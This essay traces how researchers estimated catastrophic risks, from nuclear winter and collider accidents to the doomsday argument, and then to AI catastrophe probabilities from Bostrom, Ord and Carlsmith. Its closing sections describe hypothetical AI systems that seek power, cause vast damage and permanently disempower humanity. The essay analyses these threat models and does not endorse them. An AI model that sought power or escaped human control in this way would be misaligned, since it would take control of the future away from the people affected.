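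Sagan never multiplied his total of 500 trillion lives by a probability. If he had, even tiny probabilities would have mattered. For a war certain to kill 500 million people, a one in a million chance of extinction would add an expected loss of another 500 million lives. Sagan thought it wise to consider the worst case when its probability is "not extremely small", but with so many lives at stake it is hard to say what probability is small enough to ignore, a problem similar to one in Pascal's wager. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom later made the value of future generations central to arguments about extinction.

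Sagan began his article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other predictions. Critics soon argued that his own predictions did not meet that standard.

### Winter or autumn

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes a fierce debate among scientists and policymakers that lasted for the rest of the 1980s. The best-known challenge came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Schneider had already pointed out, at a lecture by Luis Alvarez in 1979, that dust from an impact would sharply cool the land.

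In 1986 Thompson and Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model, in which winds carried warmth inland from the oceans. They found a milder and shorter cooling, more like autumn than winter, and considered the chance of the earlier apocalyptic outcomes vanishingly small. They still expected this "nuclear fall" to be ruinous, because a cold spell in the growing season can destroy a harvest.

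An earlier three-dimensional simulation, which Vladimir Alexandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran in Moscow in 1983, had still predicted severe cooling. Forty days after the war, temperatures in their model had fallen by 15 to more than 40°C over much of the globe. The worst cooling was in Afghanistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia, none of which had nuclear weapons. Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues for organising independent confirmation of the climatic danger, but also called this simulation "very crude". The simulation is better evidence that scientists on both sides of the Cold War took the problem seriously than that temperatures would fall by 40°C.

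The international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) produced the broadest study, with about 300 scientists from some 30 countries. The study's summary distinguishes between "worst case", "most probable" and risk analyses. A risk analysis needs a probability for each outcome, but SCOPE's later smoke scenarios had none. Turco and colleagues, who reported the scenarios, said readers might consider them equally probable, which is an assumption.

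By 1990, three-dimensional models gave these average falls in land temperature across the northern middle latitudes after a war in July:

| Optical depth of the smoke | Average fall in temperature |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5°C |
| 1 | 13°C |
| 3 | 22°C |

A war in winter would lower temperatures by only several degrees, because there is less sunlight to block. The table covers only three cases, but cooling increases fairly steadily across them, which counts against a sharp threshold like the one Sagan proposed.

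Turco and colleagues argued that these results had changed little since 1983. They described the original forecast as an average land cooling of 10 to 25°C, with falls of 30 to 35°C far inland, and the newer models gave averages of 10 to 20°C. That comparison is fair if one allows for the warming effect of the oceans, which the 1983 model left out. But most readers in 1983 had seen the inland temperatures without that allowance, and the newer forecast was much milder than those. Still, an average fall of 13°C is about as large as the one Sagan had said would destroy the American wheat and maize crops.

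### How high would the soot rise?

In 2007 Robock and colleagues revisited nuclear winter with a modern climate model that included the deep ocean and simulated ten years. According to Tegmark, they assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper part of the lower atmosphere. In the simulation, much of the main farmland in America, Europe, Russia and China cooled by about 20°C for the first two summers. A decade later, the cooling was still about half as great.

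In the later simulations, the cold lasted much longer than in the early studies because sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it into the stratosphere. Robock argued that a war between India and Pakistan could change the climate more than any event in recorded history. There were far fewer nuclear weapons than in the 1980s, but these results suggested that the remaining ones could still cause a nuclear winter.

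Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos challenged the assumption about how high the soot would rise in 2018. They simulated the fire itself after a Hiroshima-sized bomb and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. They concluded that a regional war was very unlikely to cause serious global cooling. Robock and others replied that Reisner's team had chosen an area with too little to burn, more like an American suburb than a crowded Asian city. Researchers at Livermore later found that the smoke stays low and soon disappears if the fires have little fuel, but rises and cools the climate for years if they have enough.

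In June 2025 the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, an independent review of the evidence requested by Congress. It proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now have, and some had assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal. The review committee thought firing about half of it was more realistic.

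The study did not try to settle the dispute. It ran no models of its own, did not predict the results of the four hypothetical wars it considered, and left out radioactive fallout because Congress had not asked for it. It found some of the largest uncertainties in the first steps of the causal chain, how modern cities burn and how much soot they produce, and in the last step, how people would respond. It also warned that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. If an estimate is the product of five numbers and each could be wrong by a factor of two, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 32. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel, and an error of about a factor of five is more typical.

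The committee wanted different research groups to model the same wars to find out why their results differ. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, still described scientists as divided that October.

### Mass famine or extinction

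In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate that more than 2 billion people would starve to death after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The American Institute of Physics, which cites their work, gives a lower figure for a full-scale war, perhaps half of humanity.

Xia and colleagues estimated deaths by assuming that countries would stop trading food, then calculating how many people each could feed with what it still produced. They did not predict how people would ration, migrate or fight. They also took the amounts of soot as assumptions, so if Reisner's group is right about the soot from a regional war, the estimate of 2 billion deaths is far too high.

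Current research therefore suggests that a large nuclear war could plausibly cause mass famine if enough soot reached the stratosphere. It gives much less support to the claim that such a war would cause human extinction. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, Australia and New Zealand could still grow enough food for their own people, though large numbers of refugees might arrive. Even if war and famine killed 99% of the 8 billion people alive today, 80 million would remain, more than lived on Earth for most of human history.

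A small population in a damaged world might still die out later, from disease, fallout or a danger nobody has modelled. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* argues that ten years of Ice Age temperatures would kill most people, but calls it debatable whether everyone would die. Studies of crop yields cannot answer that question, because it depends on whether scattered groups of survivors could feed themselves and raise children for generations.

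## How separate dangers became one field, 1983 to 2010

Sagan had counted 500 trillion people who would never live if a nuclear war killed everyone. At around the same time, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion without needing a total. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people;
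3. a nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the largest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984, so the first war would kill about 4.75 billion and the second only 48 million more. But civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If those 48 million people survived and rebuilt, nearly all of history would still lie ahead.

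Parfit's conclusion depends on the survivors rebuilding. If they had only a 10% chance of doing so, a war that killed 99% of people would destroy nine-tenths of the expected future. The difference between peace and that war would then be larger than the difference between that war and extinction, as most people believe.

Parfit did not estimate how likely either war was. His argument gave people who studied comets, weapons or machines a reason to treat these dangers as one subject, because in his view the worst thing about extinction is the same whatever causes it.

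### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter suggested in 1983 that people can infer something about how long humanity will last from how early in its history they live. John Leslie, a Canadian philosopher, developed the idea and wrote about it in 1989 in the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society. Their reasoning, known as the doomsday argument, treats each person as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live.

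Beard and Torres explain the argument using two possible totals for the number of people who will ever live, 200 billion and 100 trillion. Suppose that humanity will die out at one of these totals and that about 100 billion people have lived so far. Someone who gives the smaller total a 1% chance starts with odds of 1 to 99.

If there are 200 billion humans in all, a random one has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion. If there are 100 trillion, the chance is only 1 in 1,000. Living this early is therefore 500 times as likely if the end is near, and the odds of an early end become

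$$\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{1/2}{1/1{,}000} = \frac{500}{99} \approx 5 \text{ to } 1$$

The 1% has risen to about 83%. At Bletchley Park, Good would have scored a clue of this strength at 27 decibans.

The main objection to the doomsday argument is that a person must exist to make it. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) argues that people should count possible observers in the same way as actual ones. On this view, a future with 500 times as many people has 500 times as many chances to include the person reasoning. This divides the odds of an early end by 500, which exactly cancels the doomsday argument's increase and leaves the chance at 1%.

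Physicists and philosophers still disagree about this reply. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) rejects it and concludes that the risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* defends a more limited version, in which people should raise their estimates only for dangers that would threaten civilisations everywhere. For example, they might worry more that many asteroids remain undetected, but not that a particular asteroid is on a collision course.

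The doomsday argument uses Bayes's rule to estimate the probability of human extinction, an unprecedented event. It can only raise or lower an existing estimate, and it doesn't identify what would cause the extinction. Leslie therefore had to start with estimates of ordinary dangers, which by the 1990s included new technologies as well as nuclear weapons and asteroids.

### Drexler, Vinge and Leslie

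The engineer Eric Drexler described the danger of self-replicating machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected people to build molecular-scale machines that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one replicator took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and each copy did the same, the number would double 36 times in ten hours and reach 68 billion. Drexler calculated that with enough material the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. In practice they would run out of energy and raw materials long before that, but they might still destroy plants and animals. He proposed defensive systems and founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology.

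Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a talk on the coming "singularity" at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He quoted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He said the physical extinction of humanity was one possibility, and mentioned Drexler's fears about nanotechnology in the same passage. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. As Good had in 1965, he estimated when it was likely to arrive, but he gave no odds of extinction.

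Leslie brought the dangers together in *The End of the World* (1996), which surveyed nuclear and biological war, disease, asteroids and comets, exploding stars, nanotechnology, accidents in physics experiments and the replacement of humans by computers. Earlier writers had also listed ways the world could end, and Isaac Asimov filled a book with them in 1979. Leslie added the doomsday argument, a philosophical case for caring about extinction, and an overall estimate of about a 30% chance that humans would die out within five centuries.

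### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Three years later, one of the more exotic dangers on Leslie's list became a public controversy. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In a letter to *Scientific American*, a reader asked whether the collider might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not a realistic worry, but he mentioned another speculative possibility, a particle called a strangelet. After newspapers reported the story, Wilczek and three colleagues reviewed the danger for the laboratory.

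Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered black holes, strangelets and a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. They spent most of their effort on strangelets, lumps of matter that contain a type of quark not found in ordinary nuclei. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, sets out five conditions for a disaster:

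- stable matter of this kind exists;
- lumps of it can have a negative charge, so that they attract nuclei;
- the collider can make them;
- a lump survives the collisions that slow it down;
- it then absorbs nuclei and grows until it has consumed the Earth.

Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to doubt the first three. The reviewers also didn't have to rely on theories of strangelets alone. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, hit the Moon all the time, and the Moon is still there after 4.5 billion years. The astronomers Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this kind of argument in 1983 to show that a collider was unlikely to trigger the collapse of empty space. Bethe had reasoned similarly in 1946, when he pointed out that stars had not exploded.

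One weakness of the comparison with the Moon is that a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is nearly at rest, so anything the collision produces flies on at high speed and may break up. In a collider, two nuclei meet head-on and can leave a slow strangelet behind, which is more likely to survive. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, reports that one hypothesis would make the Moon's survival useless as evidence. Because of the difference in speed, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any slow strangelets would eventually end up in new stars and make them explode, and astronomers do not see enough exploding stars for this to happen often.

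Both groups calculated the largest risk that the evidence allowed. Kent multiplied these limits by the 6 billion people then alive:

| Analysis | Largest risk over ten years | Largest expected number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious case, first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| The same case, revised version | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

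In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that their less favourable cases still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase, improved the calculation and wrote that they were not attempting a risk analysis. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, gives the most cautious limit as 1 in 5,000 before the revision and 1 in 50,000 after it. These figures are twice Kent's, but his objection applies equally to both sets.

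Dar and colleagues had claimed that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. But their upper limit on the risk, 1 in 50 million per decade, would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over those 50 million decades. The true risk could have been zero, but their limit did not show that such a long run would be safe.

All these figures are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. Jaffe and colleagues, like Bethe, based their confidence mainly on theory. Kent complained that nobody had decided in advance how small the risk had to be. He drew on the rules for protecting the public from radiation to argue for a limit of at most 1 in 1,000 trillion a year, even before counting future generations. With 6 billion people alive, that comes to one expected death in about 170,000 years.

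Kent began his history of such risks with LA-602 and Compton's odds of three in a million. In April 2000 he had contacted Bethe through another physicist to ask where the odds came from. Bethe suggested that Compton had made them up "off the top of his head". In 1976 Bethe had instead blamed Pearl Buck for misunderstanding Compton. The exchange shows that people who assessed colliders knew about the wartime episode and used it as a precedent, including the odds, which had no calculation behind them.

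### What survivors can infer

The argument from survival would have a problem even if cosmic rays and colliders matched perfectly. The observer selection effect that distorts the Earth's record of impacts applies here too. Even if disasters destroyed most planets every 10,000 years, anyone able to study the question would live on a planet that had escaped.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence that was not biased by the fact that humans have survived. For strangelets and black holes, they could use the survival of other planets and old stars, whose destruction would not necessarily have killed anyone on Earth. They could not use this evidence for a collapse of empty space, which would travel at the speed of light and so could not be seen before it arrived, so they used the Earth's age instead.

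If such a collapse destroyed any given region about once in a billion years, a region would be only about 2% as likely to last 9 billion years after the Big Bang as to last 5 billion. Nearly all observers would therefore live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than most habitable planets, which would be surprising if collapses were common. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that collapses happen less than once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's figure that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, they put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion a year.

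In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence about most disasters. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a high rate of impacts would not favour early planets over late ones. This is right about asteroids, but the objection is weaker for a collapse of empty space, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the method, because such a collapse would also prevent later planets from forming. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, nature produces the relevant collisions only ten times as often as colliders do. That would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion.

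### The chance that the argument is wrong

Physicists had now corrected the safety case for RHIC several times, and the collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drew a general lesson. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster if its argument is sound. To get the probability that matters, one also has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

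$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

or just over one in a million. The answer is a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same would be true if the report had called the disaster impossible, as Bethe did with atmospheric ignition, since $P(X \mid A)$ would then be zero and the second term would not change.

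To gauge the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Dar and colleagues had needed about 30 steps to reach their result, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Errors can also come from the theory or from how people apply it. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested as Castle Bravo in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored reactions in one form of lithium.

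The last term, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total is only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what value to choose. The formula shows where a safety case is vulnerable, but the revised figure depends largely on the reader's own guess.

Critics also worried that the reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with a catastrophe, so dropping it is no more likely to cause one than holding on to it. They also applied the formula to their own approach and concluded that even someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

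They were writing as CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was starting the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of it killing all 6.5 billion people had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was that low. They thought several independent arguments could help. CERN's main study of black holes offered three, each covering some of the ways the others could fail.

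CERN's physicists preferred not to discuss odds. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that John Ellis, a theorist at the laboratory, remarked in 2008 that he had seen no discussion of risk "in the probability mode" since its latest safety report. Another physicist joked that quantum mechanics gave the collider a minuscule chance of making dragons that might eat people. The joke misses the critics' point, because none of them had relied on the tiny chance that quantum mechanics gives to almost anything. As in the disagreement over atmospheric ignition, physicists built the arguments about mechanisms, and people outside the experiments insisted on turning them into probabilities. Ord and colleagues, who were among those outsiders, also worked on existential risk.

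### Bostrom's paper of 2002

Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) gave the field its name and its usual definition. Its 104 references show where he got his material. He cites Drexler on replicators, Vinge on superintelligence, and Carter and Leslie on observer selection. He also cites the chapter by Morrison, Chapman and Slovic on impacts and the paper by Dar and colleagues on colliders. He refers readers to Leslie's book for several ways the world might end.

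Bostrom's paper does not cite Good, Parfit or LA-602. Good's idea of machines that improve themselves could still have reached Bostrom through Vinge, who quotes it. The omission of Parfit is more surprising, because Bostrom also stresses how much of the future would be lost through extinction. The paper therefore gives better evidence of influence from asteroid and collider research than from Parfit or Los Alamos.

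Bostrom's main addition was a category. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and set apart those that affect everyone and allow no recovery. He divided such disasters into four kinds:

- *Bangs:* intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster.
- *Crunches:* humans survive but can never develop into something greater.
- *Shrieks:* a more advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
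- *Whimpers:* such a civilisation arises and gradually loses what people value.

In his 2002 paper "Existential Risks", Nick Bostrom listed eleven "bangs", or sudden disasters that would cause human extinction, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in third. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. Asteroids and comets came tenth, although they had by far the best data.

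Bostrom also treated probability as a description of what people know. He therefore considered the Trinity test the first man-made existential risk, because people at the time had reason to doubt that it was safe, even though igniting the atmosphere turned out to be physically impossible. Bethe, by contrast, had denied that ignition was a matter of probabilities.

Nick Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion, set no date and showed no calculation, though he explained that one could assign a probability to each danger and add them up. He thought the subject would deserve serious attention even at 1%, because so much was at stake. From this he derived a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster.

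### A question on the Extropians' mailing list

Bostrom gave no source for the ignition story. On 30 May 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had helped to found, asked for one on the Extropians' mailing list. The list's members hoped that technology would let them overcome ageing and other human limits. His post, *Igniting the atmosphere ref* (Yudkowsky 2001), listed five conflicting claims he had found, including odds of three in one million, after which he wrote "(how? who?)".

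John Clark wrote in *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref* (2001) that he had heard the same odds but could not remember where. He thought Bethe had shown ignition to be extremely unlikely rather than impossible. He also told the story of Castle Bravo, which Ord and colleagues used seven years later. On 4 June, in *Fwd: Igniting the atmosphere ref* (2001), Yudkowsky shared a link to the Los Alamos report that a member of another mailing list had found.

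The messages are a dated record of an AI researcher looking for a nuclear precedent. They also show that he already knew the odds from Buck's magazine interview but had to ask whether anyone had calculated them.

### Rees, Posner and Matheny

Martin Rees, who had studied the collapse of empty space with Hut, later became Britain's Astronomer Royal. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilisation no better than a 50% chance of getting through the century without a serious setback. Beard and Torres consider the figure of little scientific value but think it drew attention to the subject. It cannot be compared directly with the earlier estimates, because Leslie's 30% covered extinction over five centuries, Bostrom's 25% covered existential disasters with no time limit, and Rees included setbacks from which people might recover.

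Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, wanted governments to compare the costs and benefits of preventing catastrophes. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. He supposed that the RHIC particle collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction each year, so the expected cost to weigh against the benefits of its research was $60 million a year. He deliberately chose a low value for the loss, less than $100,000 for each person alive at the time. At $6 million a life, closer to what American regulators used, the expected cost would have been over sixty times as high.

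Jason Matheny, who became head of RAND in 2022, made a similar calculation for asteroids in 2007, and counted future generations. He supposed that $20 billion spent on detection and deflection would halve a one in a million chance of extinction this century. If humans would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, the expected benefit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{10} \times 1.6 \times 10^{6} = 8 \text{ billion years of life}$$

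so each year of life costs $2.50, far less than most medical treatments. Nearly all of this depends on people who do not exist yet. Counting only the 6.6 billion people alive in 2007, with about 40 years left each, the same programme saves 132,000 expected years of life at a cost of about $150,000 each. Matheny's calculation combined the asteroid researchers' frequencies with Sagan's and Parfit's concern for the future. Someone who wanted to do the same for AI could copy everything except the frequency.

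### Yudkowsky's chapter of 2008

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which brought together specialists on asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and nanotechnology. Posner wrote about public policy, Wilczek about accidents in physics, and Yudkowsky about AI.

Yudkowsky argued that people wrongly expect a machine to share human motives. A powerful AI with some other goal could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it could use the matter in people's bodies for its own purposes. Wiener had made a related point with his example of a bottle factory. Yudkowsky used nuclear physics to explain how suddenly an AI might improve. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. At that rate, the number of neutrons grows about 400-fold over 10,000 generations. If each neutron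 had led to 0.9994 new ones, only about 0.25% of the original number would remain after the same number of generations.

Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement might work in the same way. An AI that gained slightly too little from each improvement would soon stop, while a slightly better one would keep going. The comparison concerns the weakest step of Good's argument, the assumption that improvements remain large enough. It shows that a small difference could matter enormously, but not whether an AI's self-improvement would continue. Fermi had measured the neutrons as his team built the reactor and could predict when the reaction would sustain itself. Yudkowsky had no such measurements, and the chapter gives no overall probability that AI will kill everyone.

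### Transhumanists among the founders

Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, and conclude that the field's first wave of research was explicitly transhumanist. Torres once worked in the field and is now one of its sharpest critics, but Bostrom's paper supports this description. In it, Bostrom classed a future where humans survived but never became "posthuman", with far greater abilities and much longer lives, as an existential disaster. He presented a draft at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute and published the paper in a journal that had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

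*The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the *Observer* (McClellan 1995), described the movement's Extropians as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members thought it was time to stop fretting about the future. But the technologies they hoped for included the ones that Drexler and Vinge had warned about. Beard and Torres think that transhumanists' focus on the possible benefits in the late 1990s gradually led them to see the possible harms. That would explain why nanotechnology and superintelligence ranked so far above asteroids on Bostrom's list.

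Transhumanism also raised estimates of how many future lives could be lost. Sagan had assumed a constant population on one planet. Ćirković estimated that each century of delay in settling the galaxy prevents about 10⁴⁶ potential lives, or 2 × 10³¹ times Sagan's total. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that one cluster of galaxies could support 10²³ ordinary humans per century, or 10³⁸ simulated ones if computers can run minds whose lives are worth as much. With losses this large, almost any reduction in risk seems worthwhile, as in Pascal's wager.

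A purely scientific account of the field's origins is therefore incomplete. The founders took their impact rates and safety arguments from scientists, but they drew some of their ideas about what the future could be worth from the hopes of the transhumanist movement. If critics are right that transhumanism has religious origins, religious ideas could have entered arguments about AI through it.

Transhumanists did not create the probabilistic method. Leslie had put machines, asteroids and war on one list in 1996, Kent had calculated expected deaths from a collider, and Posner had put a price on extinction, all without arguing for a posthuman future. The field's starting date is also open to dispute. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* begins its account of the field's growth with Rees's 2003 book. That would make Rees, an astronomer who had been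 estimating the risk of destroying the universe since 1983, the field's first prominent figure.

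## Probabilities of AI catastrophe, 2014 to 2026

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky explained how AI might kill everyone but gave no odds. Bostrom argued the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and around the same time he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed researchers. They asked people to suppose that machines would one day carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, and then to divide a probability of 100% among five outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

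Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave the worst outcome an average probability of 18%. Among those chosen from the most-cited AI researchers, the average was only 8%. Many of the others came from conferences on general AI, whose members were more likely to take such machines seriously, so the result depended heavily on who was asked. About 31% of the people invited replied, and they did not have to explain how they reached their estimates.

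### Ord's table

Ord did explain his numbers in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put very different hazards in one table. These are some of the entries, with the main basis for each:

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | telescope surveys and craters |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | the geological record |
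| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | past survival, adjusted for modern travel and medicine |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | judgement, informed by close calls and climate models |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | climate models, and judgement about extreme cases |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | judgement |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | expert opinion on when it will arrive, and judgement |

The asteroid entry has the best evidence, but it still depends on a judgement about how often an impact would destroy humanity's future. Ord put the chance that an asteroid 1 to 10 km wide hits the Earth at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 in the next one, because astronomers have found nearly all of these asteroids and ruled out a collision with those they found. If such asteroids made up the whole risk, his estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 for an existential catastrophe would imply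 that about one impact in eight destroys humanity's future.

Astronomers cannot reduce the risk from volcanoes in the same way. Supervolcanoes are about 100 times as dangerous to civilisation as asteroids and comets combined, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Ord advises.

For natural hazards, Ord could also draw on humanity's survival so far. If natural hazards had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving 3,000 centuries would be about 1 in 12 trillion. At 1 in 10,000 a century, it would be about 74%. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence against a high natural risk, though the observer selection effect weakens it somewhat.

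There is no similar record for AI. Ord started with what he took to be experts' overall view, that AI has about a 1 in 2 chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. He began with a first impression of each risk and adjusted it to fit the science. The science on asteroids is strong enough that his first impression hardly affects the estimate, but his estimate for AI still depends heavily on it.

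Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, and thought that someone who put it at 1 in 100 was not far from his own view. Moving from his figure to theirs takes evidence that is 11 times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't, or about 10 decibans on Good's scale. He thought either figure would make AI a global priority, but the expected loss is ten times smaller at 1 in 100, which matters to a government deciding how much to spend.

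Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found even this range surprisingly precise for such a topic, and he couldn't tell which disasters the AI estimate covers. Ord wrote mostly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentioned a slow handover of power to machines and deliberate misuse. The ambiguity matters because AI makes up more than half of Ord's total risk of about 1 in 6.

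In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reviewed how the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI had changed. All four depend on what people do, so they can change a great deal in five years, unlike the long-run rate of asteroid impacts.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger into steps and gave each one a probability. He was working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

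| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes plans, and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
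| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about a 5% chance of either extinction or permanent loss of control, not of extinction alone.

The table resembles a path through a reactor's event tree, but its probabilities rest on different evidence. Reactor engineers had counted how often valves stuck, while Carlsmith based his first figure on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by his colleagues' research, and the rest on arguments about incentives and engineering. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because he saw a very big difference between causing $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and defeating humanity.

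Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but fairly small increases would be enough. For example, raising the third premise from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55% gives almost 11%.

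### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky calls one mistake in this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. If a cautious person never gives any step a probability above 80%, their product cannot exceed about 26% with 6 steps or 1.2% with 20, whatever the subject. A critic could therefore make almost any disaster look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when estimating the probability of a later one. If companies have already released AI that did a trillion dollars of damage, their precautions have failed badly, so the next step should look more likely than it does today. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such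 cases.

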